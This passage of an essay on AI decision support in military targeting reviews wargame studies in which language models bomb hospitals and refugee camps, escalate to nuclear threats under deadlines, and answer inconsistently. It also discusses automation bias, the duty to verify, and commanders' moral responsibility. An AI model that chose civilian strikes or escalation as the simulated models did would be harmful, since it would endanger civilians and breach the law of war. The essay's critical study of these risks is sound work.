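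The models in those studies are now obsolete, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that found a similar tendency to escalate in 12 newer models. Other researchers have since studied which targets models choose and whether users can restrain the models. Most of this later work doesn't compare models with people, so it can rank models by aggression but can't show whether any of them is more aggressive than a staff officer with the same information.

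### Strikes on civilian targets in a simulated war

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted Rivera's design to study which targets models bomb. The simulation begins when one nation, Oceana, launches a surprise attack on its neighbour Eastland. A single model plays six nations, including a powerful friend of Eastland and a would-be mediator. In each of 14 turns, every nation picks three actions from a list of 30, and a language model referee summarises the results for the next turn.

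Half of the 30 actions are nonviolent, such as peace talks, sanctions or waiting. The other half are strikes. Five hit military targets, five hit civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five hit dual-use targets, which serve both civilians and armed forces, such as a power station. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models, with ten set in each of three regions: the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

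| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Simulations with any civilian strike | 67% | about a third | 17% |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Turns with a civilian strike, turns 1–4 | 6.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Turns with a civilian strike, turns 10–14 | 47.3% | 16.0% | 12.7% |

The models tended to avoid civilian targets, but not reliably. Every model attacked them in some simulations, which breaks the rule of distinction. Six nations taking three actions on each of 14 turns make 252 choices. Random choice would produce about 42 civilian strikes, but even Llama chose fewer than four.

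The averages also don't show how the strikes cluster. Gemini's average of 0.90 civilian strikes per simulation comes from 27 strikes in just five of its 30 simulations. Llama's 104 strikes occurred in 20 simulations. Llama struck civilians in four times as many simulations as Gemini, but both models averaged slightly more than five civilian strikes in the simulations where they made any. Someone who watched ten of Gemini's simulations could have seen no civilian strikes.

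The choice of model had a clearer effect on civilian strikes than the choice of region, which had no detectable effect. With 30 simulations each, however, only the difference between Llama and Gemini in the number of strikes is statistically reliable. The models barely differed overall in dual-use strikes, but Gemini chose them about 80 per cent more often in the Middle East than in the South China Sea, in otherwise identical scenarios.

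All three models became more dangerous as the war went on. Across all three, the share of turns with at least one civilian strike rose from 2.5 per cent at the start to 25.3 per cent at the end. Drinkall also gave each type of dual-use or civilian strike a fixed death toll, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area, and the average toll per strike rose from 16.5 to 27.7. These tolls are rough, since they come from three of the deadliest recorded attacks of each type, and the study gives a refugee camp a value of 86 in one place and 64 in another. The share of turns with a civilian strike is better evidence of the rise because it doesn't depend on these tolls.

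The rise has at least two possible explanations. Each turn's summary goes into the next prompt, so one bombed school may make another seem normal to the model. Or the models may have been responding to a war that really was getting worse, as human players might have done. The design can't separate these explanations. Either would concern a headquarters that kept one planning session open for weeks, but starting a fresh session each day would remove only the first problem.

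Drinkall presents the study as a proof of concept and warns that filling half the list with strikes may have encouraged aggression. The roles may have encouraged it too. Oceana's profile describes a country that sees military dominance as the clearest path to security, and the count of civilian strikes covers all six nations, including Oceana. A model that convincingly plays a ruthless aggressor won't necessarily recommend such actions when advising a commander.

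A fielded system would have intelligence data, a lawyer and a commander, none of which the simulation included. Its software could enforce the no-strike list, so that hospitals and refugee camps never appeared as options. The dual-use strikes would remain, and they outnumbered strikes on civilian targets by at least five to one with every model. Whether a strike on a power station is lawful depends on who else relies on it and what the attack would gain. The simulation didn't include these facts, so its count of dual-use strikes can't show whether the models chose well.

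### What a user can change

Elbaum and Panter think results like these cause too much alarm, because the experimenters used the models carelessly. Elbaum and Panter reran Rivera's simulation with Mistral-7B, a small model they expected to escalate more readily than the original models, and tried changes any user could make.

Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the model's choice of each word, reduced the average escalation score in the simulation. Each action is scored from −2 for steps such as starting peace negotiations to 60 for nuclear escalation. The average per nation was 6.37 at a temperature of 1, 3.96 at 0.5 and 3.33 at 0.01.

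The other changes added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. A summary of research on escalation lowered the average score by only 8 per cent. Telling the model to write privately about balancing its goals against the risk of provoking others lowered it by 28 per cent. When the model had to write about ways to de-escalate before choosing its actions, the score fell by 57 per cent and there were no nuclear actions, compared with about six across the ten ordinary simulations.

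Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their experiment does show that earlier results partly reflect how researchers set the models up. This part of the experiment is fairly close to practice, because a military could write instructions like those in the experiment into its software once, for all users. But they tested one small model, ten times per setting, and escalation still rose over the 14 days, though less steeply. They also didn't measure whether the nations achieved their aims. As they acknowledge, escalation is sometimes the right choice, and a prompt that makes a model more cautious might remove an option a commander needs.

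If 50 words can halve escalation, other small changes might increase it. Touchent (2026) found one such change while studying the effect of language in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*. In the study, a model advises a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a game against an opponent that can't retaliate. Launching always wins, and the prompt doesn't mention civilians or ethics. When the country was already winning comfortably and a launch was pointless, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese.

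Touchent then added an instruction to do all reasoning in a specified language. With an English prompt, the instruction to reason in English raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent, while an instruction to reason in Japanese produced a rate of 37 per cent. A user writing in English would have little reason to expect that asking for reasoning in English would change the result.

No headquarters would ask its software such a question, and Touchent presented it as a board game because several models refuse to discuss a real launch. Five of the nine models were also less sensitive, launching in nearly every condition whatever the language. Jensen and colleagues added sentences to their crisis scenarios saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. Three of eight models then chose nuclear threats or attacks significantly more often,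 by 4 to 8 percentage points, while the other five showed no significant change. Testers would have to find out which changes affect each model.

### Deadlines

Military planners usually work under time pressure, so it matters whether deadlines change what a model recommends. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In 12 of them, the scenario specified a turn by which the crisis would be decided, while the other nine had no deadline. Each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement.

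GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when a deadline was added. It was restrained without one and lost all four of its games against the other models, but it won six of eight games with a deadline. Payne placed the actions on a scale that runs up to 1,000, for all-out nuclear war, though the models saw only descriptions in words. The median of GPT-5.2's highest action in each game rose from 175 without a deadline, roughly nuclear posturing, to 900 with one, beyond a threat of all-out nuclear attack. Two of its games ended in all-out war, but only because the simulation includes random accidents that push a player's choice further up the scale. Claude's median peak was around 850 with or without a deadline.

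Payne suggests that training on human feedback made GPT-5.2 cautious, and that the prospect of certain defeat overcame the caution. This may be right, but the rules of the game are a simpler explanation. On each turn, the side that takes the more escalatory action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead wins. Holding back almost automatically loses ground, and a player who is behind near the deadline can do little except escalate. The same rules may help explain why no model chose any of the eight available concessions. Deadlines also came with particular scenarios, such as a fear of a first strike, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

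The models in these games played heads of state and could win territory by shocking their opponents, and neither is true of a model that drafts options for a colonel in a planning cell. Still, a tester who had seen GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended games would have judged it the safest of the three. Payne recommends testing models under different time limits as well as in different scenarios, which is good advice even if the games' rules caused much of the effect.

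### Plans and the law of war

In the simulations described so far, the models chose from fixed lists. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to staff work by asking nine models to recommend a course of action in 136 situations taken from real conflicts since 1945. They removed the names of countries, places and weapons, and included legal difficulties such as human shields or a military target beside a protected building. Specialists in military law wrote checklists for marking the answers.

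The larger models complied with the law far more often than the small ones. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 92 per cent of the cases where a legal limit applied, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85 per cent. Three small models that can run on a laptop did so in between 31 and 38.5 per cent, and sometimes approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that the law protects them. Units that lose their link to a data centre have to rely on whatever models run locally. Engineers often compress such models by storing their weights less precisely, and under the heaviest compression one model's compliance fell from 31 to 7.5 per cent.

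A compliance rate of 92 per cent means a breach in about one case in 12. The scenarios are deliberately hard, so breaches may be less common in routine work, but hard cases are also when a commander most needs sound advice. Disproportionate force was the most common breach, at 38 per cent of the total. The larger models mostly made subtle mistakes, such as misjudging proportionality when several aims competed. A reviewer would find such a mistake harder to spot than a proposal to bomb a hospital. All nine models also made worse tactical decisions in towns, where civilians are more likely to be nearby, than in open country.

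Models that identified the relevant legal limits more often also complied more often, and Li and colleagues conclude that most breaches come from failing to identify a rule rather than disregarding it. If so, having a lawyer or a fixed template give a fielded model the limits before it starts could reduce breaches. Gemini refused more scenarios than Claude but complied less often in those it answered, so refusals were a poor guide to compliance. The three commercial models refused every scenario drawn from the Arab–Israeli conflict, while no model refused any from the former Soviet Union, although the violence was comparable. A staff that depended on one of these models might therefore lose its help in one war but not in another.

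The marking is a weakness because the three models that applied the lawyers' checklists were also among the nine being tested. Two of them, Claude and GPT-5.4 Pro, took the top two places for compliance. They may be the best models, and the checklists leave less room for favouritism than an open question would, but human markers would have been more convincing. Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since the tests, which took place in January and February 2026.

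*ARMOR 2025* (2026) mainly tests whether models know the rules, which is a different skill from applying them to a messy situation. Its 519 questions are based on the law of war, the rules of engagement and the US military's ethics regulations. It also found large differences among the 21 models it tested.

### The same question five times

Jensen and colleagues, who work at CSIS and Scale AI, measured predictability most directly. Scale AI has an interest in the subject because it is the main contractor for Thunderforge. International-relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, half of them about how far to escalate in a crisis. Eight models answered every version of each scenario five times, with the options randomly reordered each time, producing about 380,000 answers.

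In the escalation scenarios, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of prompts. Some differences were minor, such as threatening conventional force in one run and using it in another. But for 24 per cent of prompts, the same model chose a nuclear threat or attack in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent, with five matching answers for 72 per cent of prompts, and DeepSeek-V3.2 was the least consistent, with 25 per cent.

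The multiple-choice format may exaggerate the problem, since a model has to pick one option even when two are reasonable. When the researchers reran some prompts with "none of the above" added, the models chose it in 19 per cent of escalation answers and 39 per cent of the others, often to combine two options or attach a condition. Because researchers supply the options, the format also can't test for the failure that mattered at the port, which was leaving an option out.

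Planners who ask a model once can't tell that it might answer differently the next time. Asking five times takes little effort and would expose the disagreement, which staff could treat as a reason to work the problem through themselves. Lowering the temperature would make the answers match more often, but might only hide how close the choice was. Agreement between answers also doesn't show that they are sound. Gemini was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios, but it also chose nuclear attack most often, though in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers.

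Variation alone doesn't make a system unfit for approval. The commander with the radar-seeking munition could plan around its 2 per cent error rate, but the models' rates changed with conditions that a tester might not think to record. In Jensen and colleagues' scenarios, the average share of nuclear answers was 10 per cent when the models advised the United States and 31 per cent when they advised North Korea. Some of that difference may be sensible, because states have different doctrines, but a rate measured for one state clearly doesn't apply to another.

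Jensen and colleagues advise testing each system as its users will have it, with its own instructions, documents and tools. None of these experiments did that, and none put a human reviewer between the model and the decision, so their error rates don't apply to Maven or Thunderforge. The experiments are more useful for showing what such tests should vary. A force can fix the model version, the temperature, the language and much of the prompt, and then measure what the system does, but it can't fix how long a war has lasted or how soon the enemy will act. Civilian strikes became ten times as common during Drinkall's simulations, and GPT-5.2 went from posturing to nuclear threats in Payne's games with deadlines. Short trials without time pressure would therefore give a commander little evidence of how the same software would behave in the third week of a war, with an hour left to decide.

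## What a commander can know when the system supplies the options

After the port strike, the commander can truthfully say that nobody at the headquarters knew about the two families. Under the epistemic condition, this is an excuse only if nobody there *should* have known. Whether anyone should have known depends partly on what the commander was ignorant of, and a commander who works from a machine-written list can be ignorant of more than the facts on the ground.

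### Four kinds of ignorance

The most familiar kind of ignorance is not knowing the facts behind an option, such as who is asleep on the ground floor of a building. Commanders have always lacked facts like this, and the remedy is to have someone watch the building or ask who is inside.

A commander may also not know how the system produced an option. "No sign of residents" might mean that the software searched three weeks of video and detected nobody, or that it found no records about residents. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon should require logs and a readable trace of the system's reasoning. But a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what produced its answer, so a list of the records it opened would probably help a commander more.

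Ignorance of omitted options is harder to notice, because nothing on the screen shows that they are missing. War on the Rocks (2026) contrasts this with ordinary automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and picks the wrong one by giving the machine's recommendation too much weight. In what the article calls the triage trap, the software shows a single "best" target and the commander never sees the alternatives. Training officers to distrust the recommendation doesn't solve this, because doubting it won't reveal the missing options. The commander at the port could have thought of waiting without the software's help, because every officer knows that waiting is possible, but a commander can't so easily think of a better target that only the software has identified.

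Finally, a commander may not know how reliable the system is. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that a targeting algorithm trained in one environment will produce confident, wrong outputs in another, and that operators can't be relied on to notice. For plans, even a good track record is of limited use. Pfaff's *Fighting with Data* (2026), a US Army War College monograph, points out that an operator can check a program's labelling of a tank against the sensor data, but nobody can know in advance whether a course of action will work, and even the outcome may not show whether it did. Pfaff thinks users then judge the output by whether it fits their own experience, which can reinforce their existing biases.

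At the port, the families might have been saved if the commander had known that the software had searched only for rockets, that it had left out the option of waiting, or that it often missed residents. Any one of these facts would have given the commander a reason to ask who lived in the building.

### Unpredictable brilliance

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone where strong players don't. AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have made the move. Fan Hui, a European champion who was judging the match, said afterwards that humans never play it "because it's bad". Later commentators treated it as the move that won the game.

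Simpson, who also developed the tolerance-level argument with Müller, calls this "unpredictable brilliance" in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*. Simpson expects planning software to show the same quality and thinks much of its military value will come from it. A Hoover Institution publication similarly describes the "Move 37 effect" as the ultimate prize in military decision support.

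Simpson imagines software that recommends sending a tank into a town where an army would normally send infantry, because tanks are vulnerable at close quarters. The software may have calculated that hardly any enemy infantry are nearby, and that a tank could dislodge the enemy from positions blocking a vital bridge. If so, the plan may be excellent. But the commander may see only the recommendation, which seems likely to lose the tank and its crew.

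The plan goes against the accepted principles of military decision-making, so the commander can't use them to tell whether it is brilliant or foolish. Simpson argues that the commander can therefore rely only on the system's general record. The people who tested and approved the system are mainly responsible for establishing that record. Simpson concludes that if the commander uses the system as directed, blame for a bad result falls mainly on the institutions that authorised it, whether or not the recommendation was surprising.

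Simpson accepts that training with the software helps commanders learn when to trust it, but argues that training isn't enough because an exercise doesn't include the real enemy, who adapts once the fighting starts.

The system's overall record may also be the wrong one to consult. In an invented example, a system makes 1,000 recommendations in exercises. Experts judge 931 of the 950 conventional recommendations sound, but only 25 of the 50 surprising ones. The overall record is 95.6 per cent, but a commander considering a surprising plan needs the figure for such plans, which is 50 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 36 to 64 per cent. The commander is therefore in a worse position than Simpson suggests, but can ask before the war for the system's record on surprising plans.

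The comparison with Go also makes planning software look more reliable than it is. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a later version of AlphaGo learned by playing itself 4.9 million times. No planning system has had that much practice against a real enemy, so a recommendation that looks like a mistake is more likely to be one than a similar-looking move in Go.

More importantly, a commander who can't judge whether a plan will win can often still find out whom it will endanger. A commander doesn't need exceptional military skill to see that there is a school beside the road the tank will use. Simpson's examples mostly concern risks to the mission and to the commander's own troops, and the argument is a better excuse for losing a tank than for killing civilians. It also doesn't apply to the port strike, where the plan was entirely conventional. Many human planners would have proposed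 two guided bombs at night, and the commander didn't need to understand the software's reasoning to ask whether the building was empty.

### When ignorance is an excuse

A driver who falls asleep at the wheel doesn't know that the car is about to hit someone. We blame the driver anyway, for carrying on while struggling to stay awake. Philosophers call this tracing, because it follows responsibility for a harm back to an earlier choice that left the person unable to know or do better. The earlier choice must have been a fault, the person must have been able to foresee that it might lead to this sort of harm, and it must have made a difference. If another day of watching would not have revealed the families, the failure to watch doesn't explain why they died.

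A commander can be at fault for approving strikes faster than the staff can check them. Suppose a commander decides to approve 200 strikes a day with a staff who can properly check 40. The commander has in effect chosen not to know about the other 160, even though each approval may look innocent by itself because there was no particular reason to doubt that target. If a higher headquarters set the number, much of the fault belongs there, though the commander should still have reported that the staff couldn't keep up.

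When the enemy leaves little time to decide, it is much easier to excuse a commander for not knowing what a longer look would have revealed. A commander whose base is under rocket fire, for example, may have two minutes to decide whether to hit the launcher. Simpson describes an extreme version, in which a ship's gun has to engage 1,000 incoming targets in five seconds, or one every five milliseconds, while an operator holds down a button to approve the firing. The operator is "in the loop" but can't decide anything, and Simpson considers it exploitative to put someone there to take the blame.

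The other kinds of ignorance can also be the commander's own fault. A commander who never asked how the software performed in trials can't use ignorance of its error rate as an excuse, but one who asked and received falsified figures can. Warnings matter too, including those reportedly ignored before the strike on the school in Minab, because someone who has been warned has less excuse for not checking.

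Tracing blame back to an earlier fault seems harsh when that fault is small, as when a commander who skipped a half-day briefing on the software's weaknesses is blamed for eleven deaths as if he or she had intended them. It is more plausible to match the blame to the risk the commander could have recognised when skipping the briefing. This is close to Himmelreich's view that commanders answer for the risks they take.

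### The duty to verify

The main treaty rule, in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. This covers planners as well as the commander. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Many states understand "feasible" to mean what is practicable in the circumstances at the time, including both military and humanitarian considerations. Two minutes of checking may therefore be enough for a commander under rocket fire, but far too little if drones have filmed the target building for three weeks.

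The same article requires attackers to take feasible precautions when choosing weapons and methods, to avoid or minimise civilian harm. On a natural reading, a commander who only compares the three attacks on the screen fails this requirement if a safer attack, not shown there, would have been obvious to any trained officer.

Courts judge commanders on the information available at the time, not by hindsight. In 2003, in a case about the siege of Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected, "making reasonable use of the information available". A commander who had a report about residents and didn't read it fails this test. The test is harder to apply when the report is in the database but the software's summary leaves it out. The report was available in that one search would have found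 it, but the commander needed a reason to search. I expect disagreement to center on what the force had told its officers. If they knew that summaries sometimes omit information, a reasonable commander would check the underlying reports, at least for the facts on which civilian lives depend.

 A breach of the duty isn't automatically a war crime, because prosecutors usually have to prove intent or something close to it.

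Armed forces have been slow to say what the duty means for software. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes a hypothetical commander who has ninety seconds to respond to a recommendation from a model supplied by a partner country. The commander neither built nor reviewed the model and can't fully audit it. The article notes that Australia's defence AI policy of March 2026 sets out principles but doesn't yet define an operational standard. Human Rights Watch (2026) proposes that military systems should work at a speed and scale that stay within their users' cognitive capacities.

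### Fourteen minutes or three

Slashdot's *US Army Says It Could Acquire Targets Faster With 'Advanced AI'*, which reposts a 404 Media story, reports that the US Army told the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, that it had used AI to identify 55 targets a day on a recent deployment. The Army said more advanced tools could raise this to 5,000.

Suppose a headquarters keeps ten people on shift around the clock to check targets. This staffing figure is assumed, not published by any force. It would provide 14,400 minutes of checking a day.

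| Targets per day | Staff time per target |
|---|---|
| 55 | about 4 hours 20 minutes |
| 1,000 | about 14 minutes |
| 5,000 | about 3 minutes |

If two people have to look at each target, each of them has half as much time for it. In 14 minutes, an analyst could open the folder and look at the latest images. In three minutes, the analyst could read a summary and glance at a picture, but could not ask another agency whether its records agree. To spend half an hour on each of 5,000 targets a day, the headquarters would need about 104 people on shift at all times, or more than 300 across three shifts.

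The figures are less alarming if staff can discard most candidates quickly. Not all identified targets are attacked, and if only one in 20 of the 5,000 went forward, the ten people would have nearly an hour for each, assuming that discarding the rest took no time. But anyone who knows the planned number of targets and the size of the staff can calculate the time per target before the first strike, so a force that ends up with three minutes for each could have foreseen the shortage.

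Witnesses in Congress also warned on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, because AI is taking a greater part in identifying and recommending targets and leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This was probably the hearing for which the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists speakers from human-rights groups, research institutes and a university. The testimony is a reasoned warning, but it doesn't measure how often people fail to intervene.

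### Experiments on automation bias

The experimental results are more mixed than the warnings. In an experiment by researchers writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026), people approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system, especially if the expected harm to civilians was high. The researchers found no automation bias. More detailed information closed the gap, perhaps because it gave people good reasons to trust the system, or perhaps only because it made the system more persuasive. The researchers urge caution because this is a single study.

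In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, whom they had surveyed in 2022.

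In the easier trials with an AI adviser, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. Those are percentages of all such trials, including those in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the chance of following it was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, according to the researchers' statistical model. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference.

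This is good evidence that military users don't simply obey a machine. Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials, but that figure probably exaggerates their distrust. Judging by the number of trials, it appears to include cadets who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

The experiment is less reassuring about staff who review plans. The cadets could check the advice by looking at the picture again, and the researchers left out the harder trials, in which part of the aircraft was hidden and nobody could verify the answer. A commander given a list of options often can't verify them either. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, where people miss something because the system didn't mention it, as happened at the port. And the cadets were sensible to trust an adviser described as well tested only if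 the description was accurate. A general-purpose model may have been extensively tested on one task but not on another.

Better preparation may help commanders understand the system itself. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) had 60 people work with an AI on a fast surveillance task. Some read documentation beforehand, some practised with the AI, and some did neither. Participants found it most useful to know how the AI made decisions and where it was stronger or weaker than a person. Those who practised worked out much of this for themselves and were more willing to take risks, but reported a weaker grasp of the AI's internal processes. An officer who only practised with a system might therefore become confident without understanding how it produces its options.

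The Modern War Institute describes an experiment in which flight crews had either automated cues or a paper checklist. When the cues were wrong, crews who had them made the wrong choice more often than crews with the checklist, and they also talked to one another less before deciding. Tests of individuals miss this second effect, which matters because a targeting staff relies on such conversations to pool what its specialists know.

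Research outside the armed forces helps explain why results differ. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises work showing that people skip checks more often when they have a lot on their minds. Fluent explanations also make a language model's advice more credible. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more of these errors with a consistently accurate tool than with one whose accuracy varies. People may therefore stop checking a model that is usually right.

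*Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone, and that asking people to decide before they see the machine's recommendation also reduces it. At the port, the commander could have spent a few minutes writing down two or three options before opening the software's list, and waiting might well have been one of them.

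### More information than before

Supporters of the software reply that these criticisms compare commanders with an ideal, since commanders before AI also depended on summaries, saw only a few of the possible options, and had no error rate for their staff. Joseph Votel, a retired general who once led US forces in the Middle East, told Task & Purpose that he favours using AI in target selection because it can go through huge amounts of data much faster than people. Admiral Brad Cooper, quoted by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, said in March 2026 that AI tools can do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, while humans keep the final decision.

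AI can often help when a commander lacks facts. A contributor to War on the Rocks who helped prepare a target package on a bunker complex thinks that AI analysis of drone data would have cut the work from months to weeks. In this account, the standards for a valid target stay the same, and software only helps people gather the evidence sooner. Distrust of a system can also lead to deaths. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say that its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the information.

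More information doesn't remove the other kinds of ignorance. A system that processes every report can still leave out an option. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High-Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) lists fabricated outputs and opaque decision processes among the weaknesses that come with better situational awareness. A commander can ask the analyst who wrote a summary what they read and what they left out, and can ask a model the same questions, but the model's answer may be another summary that needs checking.

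The benefit also depends on how the force uses the time it saves. If software cuts the work on a target from four hours to one, staff can spend some of the three hours saved checking whether families live there, or they can process four times as many targets. If they process more targets, they know no more about each building than before, and more people in total live in the buildings they strike.

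Where the software makes facts easier to find, it also raises the standard for the commander, because what is feasible to verify depends on the tools available. If the software can search three weeks of video for lights on the ground floor in one minute, a commander who approves the strike without requesting that search has a weaker excuse than one who would have needed a team of analysts and a week.

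## What a commander controls when choosing among supplied options

In the port strike, a commander who knows all the facts in the database may still be choosing from a list that software generated, and it isn't obvious how much control that choice gives. Matthias held that a responsible person must be able to choose freely from a suitable set of alternatives. If so, software that drops a good option takes away some of the commander's responsibility. But John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose account of control Matthias was using, think responsibility doesn't require alternatives.

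### A car that can only turn right

Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, explains the view with a driver who turns right in two different cars. One car works properly, so the driver could have turned left. The other has a steering fault, unknown to the driver, and would have gone right whichever way the driver tried to turn. The fault has no effect because the driver never tries another direction. Fischer says the driver has guidance control of both cars, because the driver steers them, but has regulative control, the power to steer somewhere else, only in the working car. For Fischer, guidance control is enough for responsibility.

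Fischer compares the faulty car to an example of John Locke's, in which a man stays in a room for his own reasons, unaware that the door is locked. Locke says that the man stays voluntarily. A critic can reply that the man could at least have tried the door, so Harry Frankfurt imagined someone who monitors a person's brain and would step in at the first sign of a different choice, but never needs to. Some philosophers argue that even in such cases the person has some alternative. Fischer answers that any such alternative is too slight to explain why the person is responsible.

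Guidance control requires that the process leading to an action respond to reasons, so that the person would recognise a strong reason to act differently and, in enough cases, act on it. The process must also be the person's own, which rules out hypnosis and brainwashing.

On this account, a short list of options doesn't by itself excuse the commander. Suppose the software would have refused every order except two bombs at night, but the commander thought it over and wanted two bombs at night anyway. The commander is as responsible as the man in the locked room. But the lock had no effect on that man's decision, whereas in the port case a missing option affects the decision of anyone who would have chosen it.

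### Waiting six hours

In one version of the port case, the commander can order any of the three attacks, call off the strike, or wait six hours and take new images, which would show children at the door. The software lists only the attacks. Any commander knows she can refuse to attack without seeing that option listed, so only the omission of the wait matters. She would have chosen to wait if the software had listed it.

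Suppose first that the commander can ask the planning staff for more options and get them in ten minutes. She then has regulative control over whether to wait, as well as over which attack to choose. If she chooses from the three options on the screen without asking for more, she is responsible for that decision, and how much she is to blame depends on whether she had reason to ask.

If new options take forty minutes and the commander has only ten, the reason for her deadline matters. If the crew in the building is about to fire, waiting six hours would let the rockets hit the port, so leaving that option off the list changed very little. But if the deadline comes from an aircraft's schedule, or from a headquarters that wants a certain number of strikes by morning, waiting was possible and someone else's time limit prevented it.

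*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) discusses a well-known case with a similar structure. A captain tells a man called Jim to pick one prisoner to be shot, and says that all the prisoners will die if Jim refuses. The philosopher Frances Kamm traces responsibility for the death to the captain, who designed the choice. The headquarters that set the deadline is partly in the captain's position, without the malice. But if the schedule is the only urgency, the commander, unlike Jim, can call off the strike without making anything worse, so she keeps more of the responsibility than he does.

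The question is hardest when the commander has no reason to suspect that an option is missing. Her ignorance can be an excuse, but did she also lack control? *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* (Fischer 1997) collects cases of people who fail to do something. John sees a child drowning and can't be bothered to help. He doesn't know that sharks would have eaten him before he reached the child. John seems responsible for not trying to save the child, but not for failing to save the child. Sam promises to babysit and forgets. He doesn't know that a scientist was ready to stop him from remembering but didn't need to. Sam seems responsible for not turning up, even though he couldn't have done so.

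Randolph Clarke and Alison McIntyre explain the difference by pointing out that if each man had decided to act and tried, John would have failed and Sam would have succeeded. Fischer ties responsibility for omissions to guidance control, as he does for actions.

The commander is like Sam under Clarke and McIntyre's test. Nothing would have stopped her if she had decided to wait. She had the control she needed but didn't think to use it, so her defence has to be that she couldn't have been expected to think of it. She would be more like John if the software accepted only orders from its own list, or if a higher headquarters had already fixed the hour of the attack and would have overruled her.

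The two situations need different remedies. A box marked "other" helps a commander whose software would otherwise reject her order, but it does little for one who never thinks of an unlisted option such as waiting. Training commanders to ask which options are missing helps the second commander but does little for the first.

### Whether the list responds to the facts

So far the only decision process examined has been the commander's own thinking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend guidance control to the whole process through which people act, including the software and its screens. They want to define "meaningful human control", the phrase campaigners and governments use for the control people must keep over weapons. They propose two necessary conditions for it, tracking and tracing.

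Tracking comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A method for finding out whether children are at a target tracks the truth if it would report them when they are there and wouldn't when they aren't. A method can give the right answer without tracking the truth. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies almost perfectly by detecting snow in the background, and would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. They add that a system under meaningful control must track people's moral reasons as well as the facts, so its behaviour should change when the facts change in a way that gives people a reason to change the plan.

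Planning software fails this test if it lists the same three attacks whether or not anyone lives in the building, even when the building is empty and the attack is justified. A force could check for this without understanding how the model works, by copying 50 target folders and adding a record of residents to each copy. If the software lists waiting as an option for six of the originals and seven of the copies, the presence of residents hardly affects the list. If it lists waiting for six originals and 44 copies, their presence usually does affect it.

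The condition does not specify whose reasons the system must track. They could be those of designers or policy-makers rather than the user, so a planning tool built to maximise enemy losses might track its designers' reasons perfectly but the commander's badly. Meaningful control also does not guarantee good conduct. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can have it fully under control.

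Wood (2026) thinks that requiring a system to track reasons is too strict a condition for control. In Wood's example, a smart thermostat learns to keep an office at the temperature its owner finds comfortable. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition may fall ill. The owner controlled the thermostat throughout but forgot about the colleague. Wood adds that international law doesn't require weapons to track reasons.

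This is a good reply for tools whose users have already done the moral thinking. It is weaker for software that supplies options, because a list of options, unlike a thermostat, influences what the user thinks about.

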